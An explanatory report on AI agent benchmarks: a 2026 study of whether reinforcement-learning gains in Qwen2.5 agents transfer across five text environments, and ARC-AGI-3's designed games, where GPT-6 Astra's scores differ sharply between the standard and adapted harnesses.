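In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's improvement from reinforcement learning carries over to other software. They used two small language models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The model attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

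The experiments used five existing environments. WebShop simulates a shopping site, SearchQA consists of questions that need a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in *Minecraft*, ALFWorld presents household chores in text, and BabyAI is a grid world. Each has its own commands and a set of test tasks separate from the training tasks.

The researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. The table shows that model's scores on the hard test tasks.

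| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64% to 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. A small part of this gain may not be real, because the model was just unlucky on some of the tasks classed as hard. The smaller model's results are similar and don't have this problem, because its own performance wasn't used to divide the tasks. After training on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 10.6 to 75.3.

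Much of what the agents learned was probably how to operate the environment. The smaller model took 10.8 turns per task in BabyAI before training and 4.2 after training on easy tasks. An agent that has learned which commands work and what the replies mean can use that knowledge on hard tasks too.

A different environment has different commands. The next table gives the 7-billion model's scores in all five environments after training in one of them.

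| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.44 points in the others. For the smaller model, the figures were 50.7 and 3.32. Three-fifths of the average gain in the other environments comes from tests in BabyAI, where an agent can see a list of the available actions at every step. Without those tests, that average falls to about 1.7 points.

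Some skills did carry over. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent now searched for the important details instead of pasting whole instructions into the search box.

Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect and cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of actions. That is plausible, but the explanation ought to apply to the smaller model too, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. The drop could also be an accident of that training run, since only one result is reported for each combination of model and training environment.

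Training in one environment after another worked well. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 on the first and 82.5 on the second, about the same as agents trained in only one of them. Agents trained in all five environments in turn did about as well as agents trained on a mixture of them, which shows that they forgot little. However, training in all five left no unfamiliar environment to test them in.

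The five test sets contain 990 tasks, and each agent attempted every task eight times, so the individual scores are fairly precise. But the sample size for a claim about new environments is only five. The BabyAI results alone change the average by half, so another five environments might give quite a different result. A generator that could vary the commands and the form of the replies, as ProEvolve varies the tools, would allow tests on dozens of environments.

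### Designed games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, deals with familiar rules in another way, by using 135 small turn-based games that its designers made, each with its own rules and no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent must explore each game to learn how it works and what the goal is. The games assume only basic concepts that everyone has. About 500 members of the public played them before the release, which let the designers adjust the difficulty and rule out the mistake in River Crossing by confirming that people could solve every game.

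A designed game is only new until someone publishes it, so the benchmark relies on secrecy where a generator would rely on random numbers. The games are divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that for the two earlier versions of the benchmark, the organisers report top scores only on hidden sets, to limit overfitting and leaks. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the semi-private set. That set is presumably only "semi" private because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the game screens during the test.

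In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test setup.

The setup is the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the rest of the model's reasoning is lost after every action. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's features to keep that reasoning between actions and to condense the record when it gets long. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at several levels of reasoning effort.

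| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what the model can remember between moves. The high scores show that GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of these games and act on them. The standard setup also tests whether it can choose what to write down and then play from its notes, and it still had room to improve at this. With its reasoning preserved, the model at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

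Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI replies that any benchmark measures a model together with its setup, and that its customers can use the adapted one. The adapted setup is also better for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

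The adapted scores carry a mild risk of environment overfitting. OpenAI tried the two settings because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on this benchmark in the standard setup. But the settings are general features and contain nothing about the games, so they are unlikely to help only on this benchmark. The more common mistake is to compare one model's adapted score with another's standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing the 99.9% without making the difference clear. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of score.

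Designed games have one clear advantage over the generated puzzles of 2025: a model can't have read about their rules. But they are expensive to replace, because each new game needs a designer and a group of paid testers, while a generator can make another thousand mazes overnight. With GPT-6 Astra already close to 100% in the adapted setup, ARC Prize is working on a successor that may test open-ended innovation.
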